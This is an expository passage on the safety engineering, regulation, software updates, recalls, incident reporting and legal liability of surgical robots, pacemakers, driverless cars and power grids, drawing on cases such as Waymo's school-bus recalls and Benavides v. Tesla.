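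Software can check some of this automatically. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) describes a tool that assigns each part of a program to a processor and then generates a safety argument for the design. A separate program rechecks the result. In the paper's examples, those checks supported between 49% and 62% of the lowest-level claims in the argument. The remaining claims couldn't be settled by how the processors were arranged, and engineers still had to search for defeaters.

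The main weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people responsible for it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. It helps to have someone outside the project look for defeaters (reasons the safety argument might be wrong), as long as that person can delay the release.

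### What the standards ask for

Several standards tell engineers what evidence to produce, and they deal with different ways of going wrong.

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 deal with malfunctions. Both require engineers to identify hazards, derive safety requirements from them, give each requirement an integrity level, and trace it through design, code and tests. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki cite an expert estimate that moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 may double the cost of development. They also explain that under IEC 61508, if one computer runs functions of different levels, the maker must develop all the software to the highest level or show that the less critical functions can't disturb the others. In the surgical example, the maker would have to give the 40 ms timer its own processor or make a very good case for sharing one.

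In the Tempe crash, the radar, computer and brakes all worked, but the car still failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards like this, where nothing has broken but a function isn't good enough for its surroundings. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The engineers then try to fix the known hazards and find unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. They can measure progress on the known hazards fairly well, but they largely have to guess how many are still unknown.

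UL 4600, whose drafting Koopman led, addresses the same problem for vehicles without a human supervisor. It requires a safety case and gives long lists of matters that the case must address or justify leaving out, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. It also calls for companies to choose measurements that would reveal errors in the argument once the cars are on the road. This flexibility is useful in a field that changes quickly, but it leaves a great deal to the judgment of whoever reviews the case.

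IEC 62443 covers attacks on industrial control systems, including those on the grid. It requires operators to divide a network into zones and control the connections between them, and it grades protection by the kind of attacker the system should withstand, from casual misusers to well-funded specialists. Zoning is meant to block the kind of route intruders took from a wind farm to the Polish turbine. For cars, ISO/SAE 21434 requires makers to analyse who might attack what, and to rate each threat by its feasibility and the harm it could do to safety, finances, operation or privacy. They must also write a cybersecurity case. ISO 26262 requires a safety case, so two teams at a carmaker can end up writing separate arguments, each assuming the other's conclusion.

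Surgical robots have their own standard, IEC 80601-2-77, which supplements the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment. It covers basic safety, such as protection from electric shock and unwanted movement, and "essential performance", meaning the functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk. Following the surgeon's hand accurately is probably one such function. Each maker has to identify the essential functions of its own robot, so two makers may produce different lists.

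### What regulators want before approval

The standards are voluntary until a regulator or a customer asks for them. The FDA has cleared most surgical robots by comparing each with a similar device already on the market. It can attach binding conditions, called special controls, to a new type of device. When it authorised a miniature robot for bowel surgery in 2024, the conditions included clinical data collected before and after sale, according to Innolitics' *DEN230025* (2024), a copy of the decision. The FDA may waive the data from after sale.

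The agency has drafted general guidance on such robots, more than 30 years after the first ones. The draft is listed under 24 September in FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a list of updates on medical devices. Kelly reports that its 50 pages cover system stability and latency, control of the instruments' motion and position, what the surgeon sees, wireless technology, cybersecurity, clinical data and training. The 5 mm claim depends on most of these.

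The FDA's draft applies only where the console is in the same operating room as the patient. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an insurer's summary, explains that the draft excludes autonomous robots and remote surgery, though the FDA thinks some of its advice may be relevant to them. The draft therefore doesn't cover remote surgery, where a lost link matters most.

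Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements and to answer questions about animal testing and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists surgical robots among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

Cybersecurity is on firmer legal ground. Congress gave the FDA new powers in a 2022 spending bill, as Medtech Insight's *Cybersecurity Guidance Update Lays Out 'Cyber Device' Rules* recounts. The bill added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the US device law. The section applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Before the FDA will authorise one, its maker must provide:

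- a plan for finding and dealing with security flaws after sale
- evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, including a way to supply updates
- a software bill of materials, which is a list of all the software components, including open-source ones

The FDA counts a USB port as a way a device "can connect to the internet." A robotic arm that takes its surgical plans from a USB drive may therefore be a cyber device even if the hospital never connects it to a network.

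The agency's guidance of February 2026 gives more detail. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes it as a minor revision that treats cybersecurity as part of a maker's quality management. The guidance recommends modelling possible attacks, controlling who can change what the device does, and hiring testers to try to break in. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out that these recommendations aren't binding. A maker can therefore choose another method, but Section 524B still requires the plan and the list of components.

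For cars, UN Regulation 155 goes further in one respect by requiring authorities to assess the company as well as the product. A national authority must first certify the carmaker's system for managing cybersecurity, and each certificate lasts up to three years. The carmaker must then show that it has assessed and dealt with the risks to each type of vehicle, including the known threats listed in an annex to the regulation. The European Union has required this for all new cars since July 2024. Many carmakers follow ISO/SAE 21434 to prepare for these assessments.

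The United States doesn't apply the regulation. Under federal law, carmakers certify that their own cars meet the safety standards, and no federal agency approves a car before sale. Some states add their own requirements, such as California's permits for driverless cars. A robotaxi in the United States can therefore carry passengers without the kind of federal security review that a surgical robot undergoes before it reaches a patient.

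The UN has regulated automated driving piece by piece, starting with level 3 lane keeping. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a much broader draft regulation, which its parent body was due to vote on that June. The draft covers cars that need no human fallback. Manufacturers would need a safety management system and a safety case, and would have to monitor their cars on the road. The cars would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which is a stricter standard than the average driver Waymo uses for comparison, and harder to measure.

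### Learned components

Most of these standards and rules assume that engineers can write down what a component should do and then check that it does so. Engineers can do this for a braking computer, but a pedestrian detector has no complete written specification. In practice, the training images serve as the specification, so anything missing from them is also missing from the specification, and tests against that specification cannot reveal the omission.

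Limiting a car to an operational design domain of certain streets, speeds and weather should reduce the problem, but strange events will still happen on those streets. As an invented example, suppose that there are 10,000 kinds of strange event, such as a person in a dinosaur costume or a sofa falling off a lorry, and that each happens once in 100 million miles on average. A car will then meet one of them about every 10,000 miles. After 100 million miles of testing, about 3,700 kinds will still never have occurred, and the fleet will meet one of those about every 27,000 miles. Fixing each surprise as it comes therefore makes slow progress when surprises are numerous and individually rare. The car may also fail to notice that it has left its domain, since it has to judge that with the same sensors, and often the same models, that it uses to drive.

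One way to make the safety case depend less on the learned model is to add a simpler checker that can overrule it, as in runtime assurance. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki point out that the checker must run on separate hardware to catch faults in the main processor. The approach is convincing for the surgical robot's speed limit, where the checker only compares two numbers, but much less so for a pedestrian detector, whose checker would need its own perception system.

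Mathematical proof is possible in some cases. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Those networks take five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could state exactly what the output should be for a given range of inputs. For a network that labels camera images, a proof can show that small changes to the pixels won't change the label, but not that the label was right.

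Other researchers have tried to replace the missing specification with an argument about data. Engineers using AMLAS, a method published by Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York in 2021, set requirements for the training and test images and justify them. For a pedestrian detector, these might specify how many images should show children, people half hidden by parked cars, or people pushing bicycles. This would probably have exposed the gap in Uber's design, but it can't cover a type of pedestrian that nobody thought of.

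The FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI treats approval more like the licensing of a doctor. According to the law firm WSGR, the paper proposes testing a device's competence against benchmarks, confirming the results with clinical evidence, and monitoring the device in use. The paper leaves open whether the agency would need new powers from Congress. The comparison with doctors is limited because a medical exam covers only a small part of what a doctor will face, and examiners rely on the doctor's general human understanding for the rest. A model may do well on the benchmarks and then fail on a case that no doctor would find difficult, so monitoring would have to provide more of the evidence of safety than it does for a newly qualified doctor.

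## Updates, recalls and incident reports

A safety case describes one version of a system, based on tests of that version. But people find security flaws in machines already in use, and attackers can start working on a flaw the day it becomes public, so security engineers want to install a patch quickly. Safety engineers are wary of changing a machine that works, because the patch may contain a new fault and may invalidate some of the existing evidence.

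In March 2008, an engineer at the Hatch nuclear power station in Georgia updated a computer on the office network. When the computer restarted, it reset some data in the control system. The safety system registered the missing data as a fall in cooling water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours.

### The pacemaker update of 2017

In August 2017, the FDA approved new firmware, the software built into a device, for Abbott pacemakers used by about 465,000 American patients. Someone nearby with ordinary radio equipment could exploit flaws in the old firmware to change the pacing or drain the battery. The new firmware rejected commands from unauthorised equipment. The FDA knew of no patients harmed by the flaws.

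Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. Meanwhile the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. The FDA published failure rates from earlier updates, which give the following totals for the whole group:

| What could go wrong | Rate | Expected cases in 465,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| The update doesn't finish, and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
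| The pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

The FDA gave no figure for the chance of an attack, and nobody had a good one, but it is possible to calculate how likely an attack would have to be to justify the update. If an attack that disabled a pacemaker did as much harm as a failed update, the two risks would be equal if 1 pacemaker in 33,000 were attacked during the rest of its life, or about 14 among the 465,000 patients. But an attack would probably happen far from a doctor, whereas a clinic can have a temporary pacemaker ready during the update. If an attack were ten times as likely to kill, one or two attacks in the whole group would be enough to justify the update.

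Even one or two might be too many to expect, since the attacker had to be near each victim, whereas the flaw in the Jeep could be exploited from another city. The FDA recommended that patients discuss the update with their doctor at the next regular visit, and advised against replacing the pacemakers, because surgery is much riskier than either the flaw or the update. For patients whose hearts depend on constant pacing, it suggested updating at a clinic where temporary pacing was available. This was sensible, because such patients have more to lose from both an attack and a failed update, so the choice of clinic matters even though their condition doesn't settle whether they should update.

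### Approving changes in advance

FDA approval does not prevent manufacturers from patching their devices, although many people believe it does. Under the agency's guidance, a change made only to strengthen security usually needs no new clearance, and section 524B requires makers of connected devices to plan for updates. The maker still has to check that the patch affects nothing else. The rules on changes are stricter for devices in the highest risk class, which includes pacemakers.

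The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without another application. Suppose a surgical robot uses a learned model to mark the bile ducts on the surgeon's screen. A plan might let the maker retrain the model on images from more hospitals, as long as it still finds 98% of the ducts in a fixed set of test images. The plan wouldn't let the maker add a function that cuts the ducts automatically, because that would change what the robot is for.

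Such a plan depends on good tests. If the maker retrains the model twenty times and always keeps the version with the best score, the model may end up suited to the test images rather than to patients. A plan also works best for changes the maker can foresee, and makers don't foresee most security flaws.

UN Regulation 156 sets similar rules for software updates to cars. An authority certifies the carmaker's process for managing updates, for up to three years at a time. For each update, the carmaker must determine whether it affects anything the authority approved, such as the brakes. If it does, the carmaker may need to have the approval extended before releasing the update. Otherwise the carmaker can release it and keep a record. A car that receives updates wirelessly must have enough power to finish the installation, and if the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version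 or enter a safe state. Like Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, Regulation 156 applies in the European Union but not in the United States.

Grid equipment changes most slowly. Engineers may have to take a power line out of service to install new firmware in a protective relay, and they must schedule this for when the network can do without the line. NERC's rules allow for the delay. At facilities rated medium or high, the owner must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. Within another 35 days, it must install each relevant patch or write a dated plan to reduce the risk in another way, such as by blocking the network port an attacker would use. The patch can then wait for the next planned outage. This is reasonable for a relay behind several other barriers, but the owner sets the plan's timetable and can extend it, so a flaw may remain for a long time without the owner breaking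 any rule.

Approving a system in advance doesn't catch a bad update. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to all its customers at once, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airports. Sending the update to a few machines first would have limited the damage. Such trials are less useful against rare faults. If an update disables one machine in 1,000, a trial on 100 machines has about a 90% chance of missing the fault.

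### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on, a problem the feature had not caused before.

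Waymo's own account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The first known case was on 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that their cars were passing school buses more often and traced the cause. The company installed a software fix between 5 and 17 November, decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, and filed the report on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

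A recall is a legal declaration that a product had a safety defect and that the company has a remedy. The word is misleading here, since no car went back to a garage. NHTSA doesn't test or approve the remedy beforehand, so any doubts about it come up later.

Doubts about Waymo's fix arose almost immediately. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, the Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, the latest on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that four days later, Waymo said that it believed the fix was sufficient and that it wouldn't suspend service in school districts.

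On 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car stopped correctly, then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus, but the Waymo had already stopped and could have safely stayed there until the bus moved off.

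In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, to check whether a recall had solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, gives the opening date as 6 November and says the agency keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

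Without that total, outsiders cannot tell how well the fix worked. The fault was widespread for only about two months before the fix, and the cars have driven through about eight months of school since. If there had been 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it, the monthly rate would have fallen by more than 60%, even though most incidents came after the fix. The fleet has probably also encountered more buses since then. The NHTSA finding does show that the hazard continued.

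### Closed lanes and police signals

A second fix also left a hazard in place. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars entered construction zones on motorways in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. On 18 May alone, seven drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The resulting recall covers 3,871 driving systems (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to motorways on 25 June.

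Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes one case, in which three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

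California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's motorways on 11 November. It called the company's motorway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then stopped using motorways in its other cities too. It pointed out that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but this is weak reassurance, because eleven incidents without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of almost one in four. That figure also assumes the incidents were independent, which they weren't, since several cars sometimes made the same mistake on the same day.

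Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers. One concerned closed motorway lanes, and the other junctions where a police officer directs traffic. The second followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company had finished updating the cars for police signals on 6 November but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

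### What a remedy has to prove

Waymo identified a cause in its school-bus filing and changed the software to remove it. But the hazard was that a car might pass a stopped bus while children were crossing, and on 12 January a remote assistant's mistake created the same hazard. A company can therefore fix the fault described in its recall and leave people almost as exposed as before. It needs to look for every way the car could pass the bus, which is the purpose of STPA's list of unsafe control actions.

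Replaying the recorded incidents with the new software is a good start, but it shows only that the cars would now handle those incidents. The company also needs to measure violations on the road per stopped school bus, rather than per mile or per month. To show with 95% confidence that its cars pass fewer than 1 stopped bus in 10,000, it would need 30,000 encounters without a violation. If the whole fleet met a hypothetical 500 stopped buses each school day, this would take 60 school days, or about three months. Waymo called its fix sufficient after less than three weeks, including Thanksgiving week.

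Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is usually cited only if a camera or police officer sees it. The number of violations per encounter would be better evidence, and Waymo's sensors record the encounters.

A fix must also avoid causing problems elsewhere. The school-bus fault came from an update meant to improve the prediction of other vehicles' movements. A car made more reluctant to move near buses might block an ambulance, so the company has to repeat even tests that seem unrelated to buses.

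Operating limits are much easier to justify than new perception software. Engineers don't need test drives to prove that a car that never uses a motorway can't enter a closed motorway lane. Waymo also used operating limits in its recall over flooded roads earlier in 2026. According to an NHTSA letter about that recall, the company tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it developed a full remedy. Avoiding motorways moves trips to city streets with more pedestrians, but such limits give engineers time to collect evidence.

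The two regulators also put the burden of proof on different parties. Under the federal recall system, Waymo could keep driving near schools while NHTSA investigated whether the fix had worked. The DMV has told Waymo that, before its cars return to motorways, it must show they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV's approach seems right for a fix that has already failed once. It would be hard to apply to every software update, because waiting months for permission would delay fixes for dangerous faults.

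### What the reporting systems miss

Regulators can question a remedy only if they hear about the incidents. Each of the main reporting systems has a different trigger:

| System | What triggers a report | Usual deadline | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's adverse-event database for medical devices | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one if it recurred | 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals | Problems that staff don't connect with the device |
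| NHTSA's crash-reporting order for automated vehicles | A crash | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for many lesser ones | Dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash |
| EU's NIS2 Directive, for operators of essential services | A significant incident affecting the operator's computer systems or services | A warning in 24 hours, details in 72, a final report within a month | Small disturbances, and attacks that look like faults |
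| EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for makers of connected products | An exploited flaw or a severe security incident | A warning in 24 hours, details in 72 | Accidental faults, most cars and medical devices |

Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. The database also doesn't record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it alone, a difficulty Homa Alemzadeh's team had with surgical robots. A report can also be accurate without revealing an attack. If someone had drained an Abbott pacemaker's battery by radio, the doctor would most likely have reported that the battery ran out early.

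The current version of NHTSA's order took effect in June 2025. It worked as intended on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo struck and slightly injured a child who had run out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to the agency. But the order didn't require Waymo to report passing a stopped school bus or driving through a construction zone, because neither caused a crash. NHTSA began its first school-bus inquiry in October 2025 after seeing media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By then, Waymo's own monitoring had detected the first case.

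Two European laws require companies to report incidents. NIS2 has applied since October 2024 and covers energy companies and hospitals, among others. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began in September 2026 and apply to products such as solar inverters. Both set short deadlines, which start only when the company becomes aware of the incident. An operator who blames a contractor, as the staff of the smaller Polish heating plant did, isn't aware of an attack. CERT Polska needed more than three months to establish what had happened there, and concludes that operators should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed incidents.

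The staff's guess was reasonable, because most stoppages are faults and a single plant sees few of them. A national team can compare reports from different plants. Suppose a country has 500 heating plants and each has one unexplained stoppage a year. The team would expect one or two a day, and ten on the same day would happen by chance about once in 1,500 years. A storm or a faulty update could also stop ten plants at once, so the team would still have to investigate. But if only two of the ten plants reported a stoppage, the day would look ordinary to the team.

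## Who is liable when someone is hurt

Recalls may protect other people, but someone already hurt needs money for treatment and lost earnings. Who has to pay depends mainly on negligence and product liability law.

### Negligence and defective products

In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

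B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose that an interlock adds $5,000 to the price of a radiotherapy machine and prevents a fatal overdose on one machine in 500. If a court values a death at $5 million, the expected loss is $10,000 per machine, so the maker should have fitted the interlock. Courts rarely have real numbers for this sum, but they weigh the same things.

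Strict product liability concerns the condition of the product rather than anyone's conduct. A maker can be liable for a defective product even if its engineers were careful. American courts adopted the rule widely from the 1960s, partly because a maker can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers. US law distinguishes three kinds of defect:

| Defect | What the injured person has to show | Example |
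|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The item differs from its own design | One surgical instrument leaves the factory with a cracked tip |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk | The Therac-25 has no interlock to block the strong beam |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk | A carmaker doesn't tell drivers where its lane-keeping system stops working |

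Only liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict, because the tests for design and warning defects depend on what was reasonable, much as negligence does. A software error appears in every copy of the program, so courts usually treat it as a design defect. The injured person then needs an expert who can describe a better design. A lawyer could argue that code which departs from its specification has a manufacturing defect, but that argument wouldn't work for a pedestrian detector that never had a complete specification.

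### Software as a product

In 1991 a US appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the information in a book is not a product. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether software is more like that information or a machine. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app, but not about the ideas in its output.

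Software that controls physical machines raises fewer doubts about liability than office software does. It is usually sold as part of a car or a robot, which is plainly a product, so an injured person can sue over the whole machine. Its failures can cause bodily injury, whereas a faulty office program usually causes financial loss, for which US product law generally gives no compensation. Software companies also limit their liability in the licences that users accept, but a pedestrian hit by a driverless car has not accepted such a licence.

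### Surgeon, hospital and robot maker

A surgeon is liable for negligence, and a hospital can be liable for letting an unqualified surgeon operate. The maker of a medical device has to warn of its dangers, but under the learned-intermediary rule it can usually meet its duty to patients by warning the doctor. The doctor, who knows both the patient and the product, decides what to tell the patient.

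In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, Washington State's Supreme Court considered whether Intuitive, having warned the surgeon about its robot, also had to warn the hospital that bought it (Owens, 2017, majority opinion). In September 2008, a surgeon used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. Intuitive had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and to tilt them steeply head down. Taylor's index was 39, he had already had three operations on his lower abdomen, and the surgeon didn't tilt him steeply because of his weight. It was the surgeon's first unsupervised operation with the robot, after two supervised ones.

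The wall of Taylor's rectum tore during the operation. He needed a colostomy bag, could no longer walk unaided and died about four years later. A doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death. The surgeon and the hospital settled before trial. The trial judge declined to tell the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, and the jury decided in the company's favour.

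The Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The state's product liability statute requires warnings "with the product", and the hospital had bought the robot. Justice Owens reasoned that a hospital needs the warnings to decide who may use the robot, just as both an airline and its pilots need the aircraft manual. The court also held that strict liability, not negligence, governs whether such warnings are adequate.

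Justice Madsen agreed with both points but dissented from the result, reasoning that Intuitive owed its duty to warn the hospital to the hospital itself, not to Taylor. Her view seems too narrow, since the main reason to warn a hospital about a surgical robot is to protect its patients. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, called the duty itself a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the law. But a hospital that has been warned can act as a second safeguard when a surgeon ignores the warnings, as the surgeon did in this case.

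The court established a duty to warn but did not decide that Intuitive had to pay. Taylor's widow still had to prove that a warning would have made a difference. Other hospitals in the state required three or four supervised operations instead of two, but experts testified that surgeons gain confidence with the robot only after 150 to 250. The new jury could also decide that the surgeon's negligence was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that ends the maker's liability.

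Nothing in the robot had malfunctioned, so *Taylor* offers little guidance on liability for faulty software. Patients can bring such a claim over a da Vinci because the FDA cleared it by comparison with earlier devices. In 2008, the US Supreme Court decided that federal law blocks most state-law claims over devices that went through the agency's strictest approval process, including pacemakers. The learned-intermediary rule assumes that a doctor exercises independent judgment. That assumption would be weaker if a robot chose where to cut and the surgeon only watched.

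### Driver and carmaker

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). That left McGee with the other 67%.

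Michigan Public (2025) put total compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla says a pretrial agreement caps these at three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce its bill from $243 million to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the cap is a multiple of the whole $129 million, which would leave the $200 million well under the limit.

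The plaintiffs argued that the car's design was defective in three ways: it let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, it had no camera to check that they were paying attention, and it didn't brake for obstacles outside its lane. Florida courts ask whether a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Under both tests, they judge the product by what was known when it was made.

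In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups argue against the verdict. They say that the features at issue weren't standard in 2019, that braking for objects beside the road would cause false stops, and that the driver was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance. They also think it perverse to punish a company for not adding more safety technology to a car that already had some.

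The features were unusual, but that doesn't settle whether they were reasonable. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a car with a hands-free system that worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. That same year, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. An assistance system can also make drivers less attentive, so a carmaker that adds one creates a risk that a plainer car doesn't have.

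Causation is the stronger objection. If Autopilot had not engaged on that road, McGee might still have dropped his phone and bent down with a foot on the accelerator. Or, knowing that the car was not steering itself, he might have left the phone on the floor. The jury had to decide what he would have done.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict against Tesla in February 2026, and the company appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

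### The British alternative

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle in advance who is responsible for a car that drives itself. A vehicle can count as self-driving only if the government authorises it and a company takes responsibility for how it drives. Regulators can fine that company or withdraw the authorisation, and the company's managers can be prosecuted if it conceals safety information. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself but must still have insurance and make sure children wear seat belts.

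If the car asks the user-in-charge to take over, the immunity ends after a set transition period. The length of that period matters because some drivers in simulators needed more than 25 seconds to take control. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

Compensation is handled differently under an Act of 2018, which requires the car's insurer to pay anyone hurt while the car was driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the maker. Someone in Angulo's position would not have to prove a design defect, at least if the law recognised the car as self-driving. A car on Autopilot would not qualify, because its driver has to supervise it.

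### Power companies

The law gives electricity companies much more protection. In most American states, the regulated terms of supply exclude liability for outages unless the company was grossly negligent or worse, and even then an injured person may be unable to recover damages. During the New York blackout of July 1977, 77-year-old Julius Strauss fell on the dark basement stairs of his apartment building. Although a jury in another case had found the power company, Con Edison, grossly negligent, New York's highest court rejected Strauss's claim in 1985 because his landlord, not Strauss, was the company's customer for the stair lighting.

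The judges feared that the company would otherwise face almost unlimited claims. If 3 million customers each claimed $1,000, the bill would be $3 billion, and the same customers would pay much of it through higher prices. One judge dissented, arguing that the company should first have to prove that liability would ruin it. In Texas, the grid operator has been immune from such claims since a 2023 court decision about the deadly power cuts of February 2021.

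These limits on liability mostly apply to power outages. When a worn hook on a Californian transmission line broke in 2018 and started the Camp Fire, the line's owner, PG&E, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and agreed to pay billions of dollars to victims of its fires. Someone whose ventilator stops in an outage may be hurt as badly as someone whose house burns, but has a far weaker claim. STPA, by contrast, treats withholding a command as just as unsafe as giving a harmful one.

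European law has a similar gap for power cuts. It has treated electricity as a product since 1985, and in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a local network operator liable when excessive voltage damaged a customer's appliances. But when a company delivers no electricity, it is harder to argue that the product was defective.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident they had little real control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. In a 2019 paper, she called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

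One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and early accounts put much of the blame on them. Another example is Air France flight 447 in 2009, whose autopilot switched itself off when ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

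The Tempe crash fits the argument fairly well. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking and given one person the tedious job of watching the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But she did have some control, since the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

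*Taylor* and *Benavides* fit Elish's argument less well. The surgeon in *Taylor* chose the patient and disregarded three specific warnings, and McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, was pressing the accelerator. Neither man took the blame alone, since the hospital settled and Tesla faces damages of up to $243 million. In Tempe, too, Uber settled with members of the victim's family within weeks. People who sue for compensation have good reason to pursue someone besides the operator, who usually can't pay. Elish's argument therefore seems more accurate for criminal charges and public blame than for damages.

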